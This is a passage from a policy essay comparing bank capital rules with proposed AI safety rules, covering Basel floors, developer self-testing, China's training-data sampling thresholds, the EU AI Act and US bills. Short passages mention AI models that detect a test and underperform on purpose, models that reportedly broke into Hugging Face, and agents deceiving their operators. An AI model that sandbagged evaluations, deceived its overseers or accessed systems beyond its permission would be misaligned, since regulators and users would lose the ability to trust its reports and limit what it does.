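Supervisors missed all this despite having approved every model. They had hundreds to check, looked at them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates.

### Fifteen banks and the same borrowers

American regulators could also compare different banks' estimates for the same loan. When several banks share a large loan, each has to estimate the chance that the borrower will default, so their estimates should be close. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, examined 14,870 such loans and the estimates of 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the same loan, while another's averaged 69% above it.

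Banks with less capital tended to give lower risk estimates. The estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point less in a bank's capital ratio, which is roughly a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%. The relationship also held within individual banks as their capital changed, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect a more relaxed attitude to risk at banks with little capital. It was weaker for companies listed on the stock market, where banks have less freedom to form their own view.

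This study is weaker evidence of understatement than the German one, because it compares banks' estimates with each other rather than with actual defaults. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their official requirements. Banks can also disagree for honest reasons. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) links differences between banks' estimates to their choice of model and to private information about the borrower, as well as to incentives. Still, the two studies of understatement found the same tendency in different countries and with different methods, and incompetence alone would not explain why the errors favoured the banks that most needed capital.

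### Two crude minimums

The Basel Committee responded with two limits on what a bank could gain from its models. The first, part of the Basel III reforms that began in 2010, is the leverage ratio. It requires capital of at least 3% of everything the bank has lent or invested, without any risk weights. The second, from 2017, is the output floor. A bank may still use its models, but the total they produce cannot fall below 72.5% of the total under the standard weights:

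> risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the models' total) and (72.5% × the standard total)

Suppose a bank has lent 1,000 to companies in the safest group in the German table, and the standard weight for all of them is 100%. The leverage ratio counts only the better kinds of capital, but this example leaves that out.

| How the requirement is set | Capital for loans of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Standard weights | 80 |
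| The bank's own models | 19 |
| The same formula with actual default rates | 61 |
| Leverage ratio (3% × 1,000) | 30 |
| Output floor (72.5% × 80) | 58 |

Here the leverage ratio recovers about a quarter of the missing capital and the output floor recovers nearly all of it. The floor also removes part of the incentive to lower risk estimates, because a bank already at the floor gains nothing by lowering them further.

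But the floor applies to the bank's total. Suppose the same bank also lends 1,000 to companies in the riskiest group, for which its models require 135. The modeled total is now 19 + 135 = 154, which is above the floor of 72.5% × 160 = 116. The floor therefore has no effect, even though actual default rates would have required 204.

Crude minimums also recreate some of the problems of fixed weights. A bank with safe loans must hold more capital than its models require, so it can take on riskier loans without holding more capital until the models' requirement reaches the minimum. This is a reason to keep the refined measure and use the minimum as a backstop.

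According to the Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017), banks cannot reliably model loans that rarely default. The reforms restricted the use of models for loans to large companies and other banks, and set minimum values for the estimates banks could still make. They also abolished models for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud, fines and computer failures, because these losses are hard to predict.

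### The floor and the leverage ratio in late 2026

The committee first planned to start the output floor at 50% in 2022 and raise it to 72.5% by 2027. The revised timetable runs from 2023 to 2028 and sets the floor at 65% for 2026, according to Regnology, which sells reporting software to banks. Not all countries follow it. The European Union has adopted the floor but is still phasing it in. By June 2025, its banks were reporting under the final rules for every kind of risk except market risk (the risk of trading losses), according to BIS's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 30 June 2025*.

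The United States already has a stricter rule on paper. The OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) explains that the largest US banks must calculate their capital requirements both with their own models and with standard weights, and meet whichever is higher. In effect, this sets a floor of 100% of the standard requirement. In March 2026 the federal banking agencies proposed to replace the two calculations with one. Under the proposal, banks could no longer use their own models for loans or operational risk, so those requirements would not need a floor.

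By contrast, the proposal would let banks keep using approved models for market risk. The standard calculation would become a cap, whereas the international rules make it a floor, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). A bank whose model showed unusually high risk could therefore hold the lower standard amount of capital. Michael Barr, the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against the proposals, warned of an international "race to the bottom". In *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026), Federal Reserve staff members Aiken, Barger and colleagues argue that a bank's own models capture trading risk more accurately when the data and the models are good.

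In early December 2026 these rules were close to final but not yet law. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve had scheduled its vote for 10 December.

American regulators have loosened the leverage ratio for the largest banks. It used to be 5% for the parent company and 6% for its banking subsidiaries, as Mondaq reports. Since April 2026 subsidiaries have faced a requirement of at most 4%, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). The Federal Reserve wanted the ratio to serve as a backstop again. When the ratio is the requirement that limits a bank, the bank needs as much capital for government bonds as for risky loans, so it has less reason to deal in the bonds. The regulators' reasoning fits the purpose of a crude minimum, though it doesn't settle whether 4% is too low.

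### Developers that test their own models

A developer's evaluation of its own model resembles a bank's estimate of the risk of its own loans. The developer chooses the questions, the prompts, the number of attempts and when to stop. The score can come out low without any single choice being dishonest, much as German banks understated risk without changing any old estimates.

Anthropic and OpenAI now classify their models cautiously, but the German data suggest that they might not continue to do so under a legal capability ceiling. In the same years, the same banks gave low estimates of risk when their capital requirements depended on the estimates, and accurate ones when nothing did. A developer could lose all the revenue from a model if it scored just above the ceiling instead of just below it.

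The bank studies suggest that a regulator should check most carefully the developers with the most to lose from a high score, such as one whose previous model only just passed. It should also look for the equivalent of a bank's interest rate, a figure the company produces for some purpose other than compliance. If a developer tells the regulator that a model is weak at virology but advertises it to vaccine companies, the regulator should compare the official test with what the developer's sales staff show customers.

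Having several laboratories test the same model would allow the same kind of comparison as the American loan data. An outlier would stand out, as the bank 25% below the median did. However, Plosser and Santos warn that banks that know about the comparison may start to report what they expect the others to report. The laboratories should therefore submit their results before seeing anyone else's, and the developer should not be able to choose all the laboratories. Plosser and Santos also note that banks faced no specified penalty when their models performed badly. An AI law could impose a penalty when an independent tester, using ordinary methods, gets a much higher score than the developer reported.

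### Baseline filtering, whatever the score

An AI law modelled on the leverage ratio might read:

> The developer shall filter hazardous biological and chemical material from its pretraining data to the published minimum standard, whatever the model scores on any test. The model must also stay below the permitted level on the designated test.

Neither half excuses a developer from the other, which makes this stricter than a deemed-to-comply method.

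The minimum would matter most when the evaluation was wrong. If the testers missed an ability, or the model detected the test and scored below its ability, the developer would still have removed the most dangerous documents. A company that trains a model only on children's stories would also have to run the filter, just as a bank that holds only government bonds has to meet the leverage ratio. That seems acceptable, since the filter would cost the company little to run.

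It is difficult to decide how strict the minimum should be. Requiring developers to remove all virology would damage useful models. It would also make careful evaluation almost pointless, because the result would rarely change what a developer had to do. American regulators decided that the leverage ratio had roughly this problem. A better minimum would cover a short list of material that few legitimate users would miss, and leave the harder judgements to evaluation.

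The output floor lets a bank offset a very low estimate for one group of loans against a high one for another. A developer could do the same if the law limited only a model's average score across subjects. A model that was excellent at virology could then pass because it was poor at chemistry. Both the filter and the ceiling should therefore apply separately to each hazardous subject.

A filter would be a weaker backstop than capital, though. Capital absorbs losses from any cause, including ones nobody foresaw. Filtering reduces one contributor to an attack, does nothing about documents a user supplies later, and is easy to undo in an open-weight model. The leverage ratio is also easier to verify than a filter, because an inspector can check it against a bank's audited accounts.

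### Defaults are common and catastrophes are not

Anyone can check a bank's model eventually, because borrowers default all the time. Suppose a bank estimates that 180 of its 10,000 borrowers (1.8%) will default in a year, and 250 (2.5%) do. If defaults were independent, chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so one year would be enough to show that the model was wrong. But defaults come in waves during recessions, so a supervisor might need several years of data.

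Suppose a developer calculates that its model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophic attack. If that is correct, the chance of ten years without an attack is 99%. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the chance is still about 90%. Ten years without an attack would therefore provide almost no evidence about which figure was right, and by then the model would be long out of date.

On this point, the bank evidence probably makes self-evaluation in AI look better than it deserves. Researchers found the German banks' errors because they could examine tens of thousands of loans a year. Where banking regulators lacked such data, they eventually restricted or abolished the banks' own models. If AI regulators followed the same policy, catastrophic misuse would be among the last risks for which they should rely on a developer's own calculations. This is a strong argument for a minimum requirement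 that does not depend on those calculations.

AI regulators have one advantage over bank regulators, who cannot rerun a year to see whether a borrower would default again. An independent laboratory can repeat a developer's test on the same model, which would catch a developer who reported a false score or barely tried to draw out the model's abilities.

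## China's sampling thresholds for training data

If a law requires developers to filter their training data, inspectors need a way to tell whether the filter worked. China's standards for generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, set numerical tests for this. They limit the share of unlawful content in training data, specify how many items to sample and set pass rates for the finished model's answers. The sampling suits the political and illegal speech that the standards mostly target. But weapons knowledge is so rare in training data that a dataset could meet the percentage limits without any filtering for it.

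### Voluntary standards and a compulsory assessment

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set the thresholds in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document that followed a preliminary draft of October 2023. The document is not a law, but it supports China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which require a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the document sets the standard for that assessment. A company may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and it submits the report when it registers its service with the authorities.

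In the document, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company can fail to follow a recommendation without affecting its overall result. It can also depart from a requirement if it explains its alternative and proves that it is equally effective. American rules have similar equivalency clauses.

National standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) covers the whole service, while *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) covers training data in more detail. Both have numbers beginning with GB/T, the prefix for recommended national standards. A catalogue also lists the agency's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification*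 (2025), issued the same day, as recommended. A "shall" in these standards therefore binds only companies that want or need to show that they conform. Many probably do need to, because the general standard supports official registration and testing.

| Rule | Figure | Status | Means or ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a data source | Over 5% unlawful content in a sample, before or after collection | "Shall" in 2024 and 2025 | Ends for the data, means for the model |
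| Filter all training data | Keywords, classifiers, manual checks or other methods | "Shall" in 2024 and 2025 | Means |
| Check the data by hand | At least 4,000 items, at least 96% clean | "Shall" in 2024. In 2025, the pass mark in the data standard and a reference method in the general one | Ends for the data, means for the model |
| Check the data with software | At least 10% of all data, at least 98% clean | As for the hand check | Ends for the data, means for the model |
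| Keep a keyword list | At least 10,000 terms, updated weekly | "Should" in 2024, reference method in 2025 | Means |
| Test the model's answers | At least 90% acceptable, on 1,000 or more questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | The 90% is a "shall". The size of the bank was a "should" in 2024 and is a reference method in 2025 | Ends |
| Test its refusals | Refuses at least 95% of 300 or more forbidden questions and at most 5% of 300 or more permitted ones | "Shall" in 2024, reference method in 2025 | Ends |

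The limits on data are the hardest to place on the grid. They require a result and leave the method open, but the result concerns the data, which is only an ingredient of the model. A limit on the sulfur in coal would be similar, since it would require a result from the mine but prescribe the type of fuel the power plant burns. All the rules in the table address one pathway to harm. The surrounding duties to keep records, appoint responsible managers and assess one's own service are management-based regulation.

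A model can fail the refusal test by refusing too few questions or too many, just as a package can fail its test with either the panel of children or the panel of adults. The questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

### What counts as unlawful content

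The standards list 31 risks and define unlawful content mainly through 29 of them. Eight of the 29 violate what the list calls socialist core values, including subversion, separatism, harm to the country's image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The other two risks on the full list are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice.

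None of the 31 listed risks mentions biological or chemical weapons. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as promoting terrorism, or fall under a catch-all for content that other laws prohibit. An ordinary virology paper would fit neither category, although researchers removed papers of that sort in the filtering experiments. Under the 2024 document, companies should pay attention to the risk that AI could help create such weapons, but the document includes no test for this. The main text and risk list of the 2025 general standard do not mention weapons.

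China covers weapons knowledge in separate guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) recommends strict selection of training data to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, but it sets no threshold and gives no method of checking. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the 2025 version kept the recommendation, and they stress that the framework is not binding. According to China Daily, the 2025 version also warned that broad datasets may contain basic weapons knowledge and that some systems can retrieve more, which is the same gap that the filtering experiments found.

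TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed in September 2026. In an interview carried by the Chinese-language site 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng said regulators can use this version as a yardstick when they supervise companies, though it is not compulsory.

Sheehan and Singer write that control of political content has mainly driven China's binding AI rules. They also expect China to turn this kind of guidance into technical standards faster than the United States would, and note that a draft plan for such standards appeared four months after the first framework. If officials wrote standards for weapons data, reusing the existing percentages and sample sizes would be the easiest course, but it would be a mistake.

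### Looking for one document in 10,000

Take the earlier example of 100 million documents, 10,000 of them hazardous, or one in every 10,000. A random sample of 4,000 would contain 0.4 hazardous documents on average, and the chance that it contains none is

> (1 − 0.0001)^4,000 ≈ 67%

So even a reviewer who made no mistakes would find no hazardous documents in a sample of the unfiltered data about two times in three. The table compares the unfiltered data with the same data after a filter has removed 95% of the hazardous documents.

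| | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 10,000 | 500 |
| Expected number in a sample of 4,000 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the sample contains none | 67% | 98% |
| Result if at least 96% must be clean | Pass | Pass |

Both the filtered and unfiltered sets would pass the Chinese limit, which allows up to 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000, or 4%. At that rate, a training set of 100 million documents would contain four million hazardous ones, 400 times as many as the unfiltered set does.

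Even if the permitted number were zero, a clean sample could not rule out a training set with seven times as much hazardous material as the unfiltered one in the example. When a sample of n items contains no hazardous ones, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. For 4,000 items, that is 0.075%, or 75,000 documents in 100 million.

Larger samples soon become impractical. Showing that fewer than 10,000 hazardous documents remain would take a sample of about 30,000 with no hazardous documents in it, and showing that fewer than 500 remain would take about 600,000. At a minute per document, a specialist would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years, to review 600,000. If 500 did remain, a sample that size would probably contain a few of them, and the developer would fail to show that the number was below 500.

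The Chinese sample still works for its own purpose, because a few thousand items are enough to check for common content. A training set that was 5% unlawful would pass the 4,000-item check less than 1% of the time, while one that was 3% unlawful would almost always pass.

In the unfiltered set, the 10% software check would cover 10 million documents, including about 1,000 hazardous ones. That sample is large enough, but the score would mostly reflect how often the software wrongly flagged harmless documents. A classifier that caught 95% of hazardous documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag about 101,000, of which only 950 were hazardous. The data would score 99% and pass. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3% instead, the same data would score 97% and fail.

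A developer could also check the data with the same classifier that filtered it. At the same threshold, the classifier would flag nothing and the data would score 100%, even though 500 hazardous documents remained. Neither the 2024 document nor the data standard requires a different classifier for the check.

The data standard has one stricter test, in which auditors sample at least 1,000 items that have already been through the filter. Any unlawful item in the sample must be one that the company had recorded and kept out of training. An earlier draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), proposed sampling only 100 items and checking only for records that the company had screened each one. Read literally, the final version allows no missed items, which is hard to reconcile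 with a 96% pass mark elsewhere in the same standard. Even so, a sample of 1,000 items from the unfiltered set would contain nothing hazardous about 90% of the time.

### Why percentages suit some harms better than others

A percentage is a reasonable measure when harm grows with frequency. A model trained on twice as much abusive text may well produce more of it, and a government may be willing to tolerate a little. With weapons knowledge, the number and content of the documents matter more than their share of the dataset. A developer could halve the percentage by doubling the dataset with harmless documents, and the model would still be trained on every hazardous one.

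The 5% limit on sources can be diluted in the same way. Under the general standard, a source can be a website's domain, a data provider or an open-source dataset. Suppose 100 of a website's 1,000 documents are hazardous. A company that collected directly from the site would have to reject it, because 10% of its content is hazardous. If the company got the site's documents through an open dataset of 100 million documents, the 100 hazardous ones would make up 0.0001% of that source. A rule for weapons data would have to require checks of sources at the smallest practical scale, because hazardous papers tend to cluster in a few journals and archives.

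The limits on answers would also be unsuitable. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and can answer 15 of 300 questions that it should refuse. That may be tolerable for insults or political errors, but one complete answer about weapons could be enough, and a determined user would keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the refusal, a user who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

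### Enforcement so far

The enforcement reported in 2026 concerned duties other than sampling training data. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking rules on labelling AI-generated content. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) likewise attributes the year's tougher enforcement to labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

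Labels are much easier to police than training data, because anyone can see whether a video has one. Companies submit their data assessments to the authorities, but the 2024 document does not require them to publish the results. So outsiders cannot tell from the rules how much data a company rejected, how often companies fail, or whether officials repeat the sampling.

Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the companies that helped draft the State Administration for Market Regulation's general standard, so leading developers had a chance to object to requirements they could not meet. This is weak evidence that the limits are achievable, but not that companies observe them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies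 compete and how quickly they update their models.

### What an auditor could check instead

An auditor would learn more by testing the filter than by searching the filtered data. The most direct test is to secretly add known hazardous documents, say 400, to the raw data, let the developer's filter run and count how many it removes. If it removes 380, its catch rate is 95%, with a margin of error from about 92% to 97%. The auditor then takes out the remaining 20 before training begins.

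The planted documents have to resemble real ones, unlike the machine-written test documents that may have misled Anthropic's researchers. A good set would include scanned papers, documents in several languages and texts that avoid the obvious keywords. Each document would also need a believable source record, since the Chinese data standard requires one for every item and a developer could spot 400 documents without one.

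The auditor should also sample what the filter removed. In the example, the filter discards about a million documents, of which 9,500 are hazardous. A sample of 4,000 from that pile would contain about 38 hazardous documents, compared with 0.02 in a sample of the same size from the data that the developer kept. Combining the two results gives an estimate of what remains:

> 9,500 ÷ 0.95 − 9,500 = 500

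This depends on the assumption that real hazardous documents are as easy to catch as the planted ones, but it is still far more informative than a bound of 75,000. The same sample would also show how much harmless science the filter discarded.

Logs take less work to inspect. The State Administration for Market Regulation's data standard requires companies to record how they handled the data they filtered, and auditors to check the name of the data, the method, the results and the action taken. These records can show that a filter ran but not that it worked, and a dishonest company could invent them.

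Rerunning the filter would help expose invented records. The auditor picks a random part of the raw data, applies the developer's declared filter and threshold, and compares the output with the data used in training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training set in a day and a half, so repeating 1% of the job would take less than half an hour on the same equipment. China's requirement to separate training data into labelled batches would make it easier to find the training data that corresponds to the sample.

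For this to work, developers would have to keep the raw data and the exact version of the filter. But for fine-tuning data, the smaller collections that developers use to adapt a model after pretraining, the Chinese data standard requires companies to promptly delete temporary files from filtering. A filtering mandate would need to exempt secure copies that auditors can use from this kind of deletion rule.

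A regulator could also run every developer's filter on the same planted documents, just as American supervisors could compare banks' estimates for the same loan. This would reveal which companies use a short blocklist or a lenient threshold. The law could then set a minimum share of planted documents that a filter must catch, instead of a maximum percentage of hazardous text.

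## European and American rules for frontier models

China's standards set numerical rules for training data, though these are poorly suited to weapons knowledge. Neither Europe nor the United States requires developers to filter hazardous material out of training data or sets a maximum score on a test of dangerous ability. Their rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are mostly management-based regulation, in which a developer writes and carries out its own plan for reducing risk. In Europe, developers that fail to do this now face large fines. In the United States, the duty rests on a few state laws and voluntary commitments, while Congress considers several proposals, one of which would let the government stop a model's release.

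### Risk tiers that developers write themselves

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, drafted by independent experts, is the part that covers weapons. Developers may comply in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but GovAI notes that the Code also informs how the Commission judges the alternatives. The Code plays a similar role to New Zealand's acceptable solutions, except that it mostly describes how to manage risk instead of how to build the product.

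For biological weapons, a developer that signs the Code has to:

1. Write scenarios of how the model could contribute to an attack. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together form one of four risks that every signatory must examine.
2. Define tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's present ability.
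3. Test the model, with elicitation at least as good as the attackers in the scenarios could manage.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail.
5. If it is not acceptable, withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The developer chooses each tier's test, threshold and consequence, so the tiers are not strict capability ceilings. It can sell a model that has reached a dangerous tier if it concludes that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. The Code therefore limits the risk that the developer judges to remain after safeguards, which is closer to a limit on access than to a limit on the model. The developer also writes the scenarios, so it decides how skilled an attacker its testers have to match.

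The Code's list of example safeguards begins with filtering training data. Its illustration is data that might cause undesirable behavior in a model, such as writing out reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer, and does not involve weapons. A developer could therefore comply without removing any virology papers.

The Code indirectly puts some pressure on developers of open-weight models to filter their training data. It requires safeguards that suit the way a developer releases its model and that withstand attacks such as retraining. For open weights, that rules out much of the Code's list of safeguards, including monitoring and refusals. If an open-weight model reached a dangerous tier, its developer would probably have to filter the data or keep the weights private. Filtering may not be enough, since retraining can undo it with little compute.

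### Outside testers and the model report

The Code is more specific about testing than about safeguards. A developer must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already on the market, or an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, found nobody qualified. After release, the developer must also give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exemption for similarly safe or safer models applies. It normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days, and it cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Researchers would therefore have some of the freedom to test AI models that the West Virginia engineers had to test cars.

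The exemption for similar models is the closest the Code comes to setting a maximum score. A new model qualifies if it scores no higher than a reference model on tests of general and hazardous ability, and if the developer foresees no materially different danger. But a model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. Existing models thus get some of the favourable treatment that the Clean Air Act gave existing power plants.

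Each developer sends a model report with its results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify the decision to release the model, include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. That last requirement is useful because it makes a company say in advance what would change its mind. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not done this for Mythos 5.2. For its most capable models, a developer normally updates the report at least every six months.

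The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and the Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it gets an interim version. The developer can release the model without the Office's approval. The Office may therefore object to a developer's reasoning about an open-weight model only after thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 but became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), published by the Chinese business news site Yicai. It can also require a company to take a model off the market. Stan's *The EU can now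 inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million.

The Office soon used these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of the companies, describes the requests from the companies' perspective in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

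The European Commission is short of staff to enforce the AI Act, however. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people a week before enforcement began. A small team depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, 高 reports.

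In October 2026, GovAI criticised the rules themselves for leaving developers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. Suppose one company sets its danger tier at doubling novices' scores in a planning exercise and reports a ratio of 1.8, while another sets its tier at 60% on a troubleshooting exam and reports 48%. Both companies have followed the Code, because each tier is measurable and lies above the model's current ability. But the AI Office cannot tell from these figures which model is more dangerous, or whether either tier is set at the right level.

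GovAI's proposed remedies include a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people, published tests of how well safeguards work, and a specific response for each capability threshold. The last would probably change the most, because developers now describe in general terms what safeguards they would need at each threshold. If reaching a threshold instead triggered a specific action, outsiders could check whether the company had taken it, though each developer would still decide where to set the threshold. GovAI adds that some of its recommendations need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code.

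The AI Office may soon have a common test for models. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the Office had chosen it to develop biological threat evaluations, as part of a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI. GovAI belongs to the same group, so it has some interest in more standardised testing. If the Office ran the same evaluations on every major model, it could at least rank them. To create a capability ceiling, it would also have to set a pass mark and prohibit models that failed.

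Specialised biological models may fall outside all of these rules. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined whether the duties cover models such as ESM3, which works with proteins. They found this uncertain because the Act's wording is ambiguous, and they argue that it would be desirable for the duties to apply. Few biological models have any safeguards, so a clear rule might make the most difference here.

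### State laws and House bills

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Neither law prescribes data filtering or sets a maximum score on capability tests. Developers decide how to test their models, and each state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. In California, these include a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but the state does not decide what level of hazardous ability the framework should allow.

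Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national version in June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Each developer would have to publish a framework stating whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk and what thresholds it used to decide. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition specifies the harms but not how capable a model must be to create such a risk.

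Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, or $365 million for a full year. That is 73% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, but less than 2% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A European fine based on turnover would not shrink in this way as a share of revenue as companies grew.

For three years, the draft would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use or deployment. A state filtering mandate would almost certainly be overridden, since filtering is part of development. A state capability limit that applied only when a company offered a model to the public might survive as a rule about deployment, though companies would surely argue that it regulates development. The draft would also override a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to post summaries of their training data.

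In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that Baeza Garcia (2026) describes as drawing on the larger draft in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Developers' duties would vary with their size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027.

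### A federal power to block a model

The Senate negotiations could produce stronger rules. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on talks among the senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge these decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

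A duty of care is a general duty, like the duty to keep a workplace free of recognised hazards. The power to block a release is closer to a capability ceiling, but without a numerical threshold. Whoever held the power would soon need a threshold, or at least a written test, because a company that lost months of revenue would ask a judge to define "unsafe". The law would also have to assign the burden of proof, which can decide the result when a test is short.

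Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. In October she published a six-point framework giving the main role to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. NIST would set the standards, government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance, but the framework leaves the penalties undecided. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be suited to questions such as whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division is sensible because the government can also handle secret test questions more easily than a private laboratory can.

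OpenAI has asked for binding rules too. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company's September 2026 proposal calls for common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "alignment-evaluation gates" that a model must pass before release. Such a gate is an outcome rule in form, but alignment concerns whether a model behaves as people intend, so a model could pass and still know a great deal about dangerous viruses. Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI also backed four California bills, on subjects including independent evaluation, standards for auditors and screening for biological threats, and the governor signed two of them that week.

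The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order in early June set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and in September President Trump and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards would cover how a company should manage itself, so the accord also belongs with the process rules.

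| Measure | State in December 2026 | Means, outcome or process | Who tests | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | In force, enforceable since August | Process | The developer, usually with outside evaluators. The AI Office can test too | Corrective orders, removal from the market, fines |
| California's SB 53 | State law | Process | The developer | Civil penalties |
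| New York's RAISE Act | State law | Process | The developer | Civil penalties |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Discussion draft from June | Process | The developer | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July | Process | The developer, with independent audits | The June draft it comes from has daily penalties |
| Senate draft | No text when Reuters reported on it in September | General duty of care, plus a power to block releases | In dispute | The government blocks the model, and the company can sue |
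| Cantwell framework | Principles from October, no bill text | Standards that NIST would write, of any type | Government and outside groups | Undecided, possibly civil or criminal penalties |
| OpenAI's request | Company proposal from September | Process, with an outcome test for alignment | Independent assessors using common protocols | A model that fails the gate stays unreleased |
| White House accord | Voluntary. Standards due on 31 January 2027 | Process | The companies, with auditors they hire | No fine, because the commitments are voluntary |

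### The argument for regulating management

Coglianese and Crum have given the fullest defence of this approach. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which keep a car on an existing road, and management duties to a leash, which lets a dog explore while a person keeps hold of it. They think AI is too varied and changeable for fixed rules.

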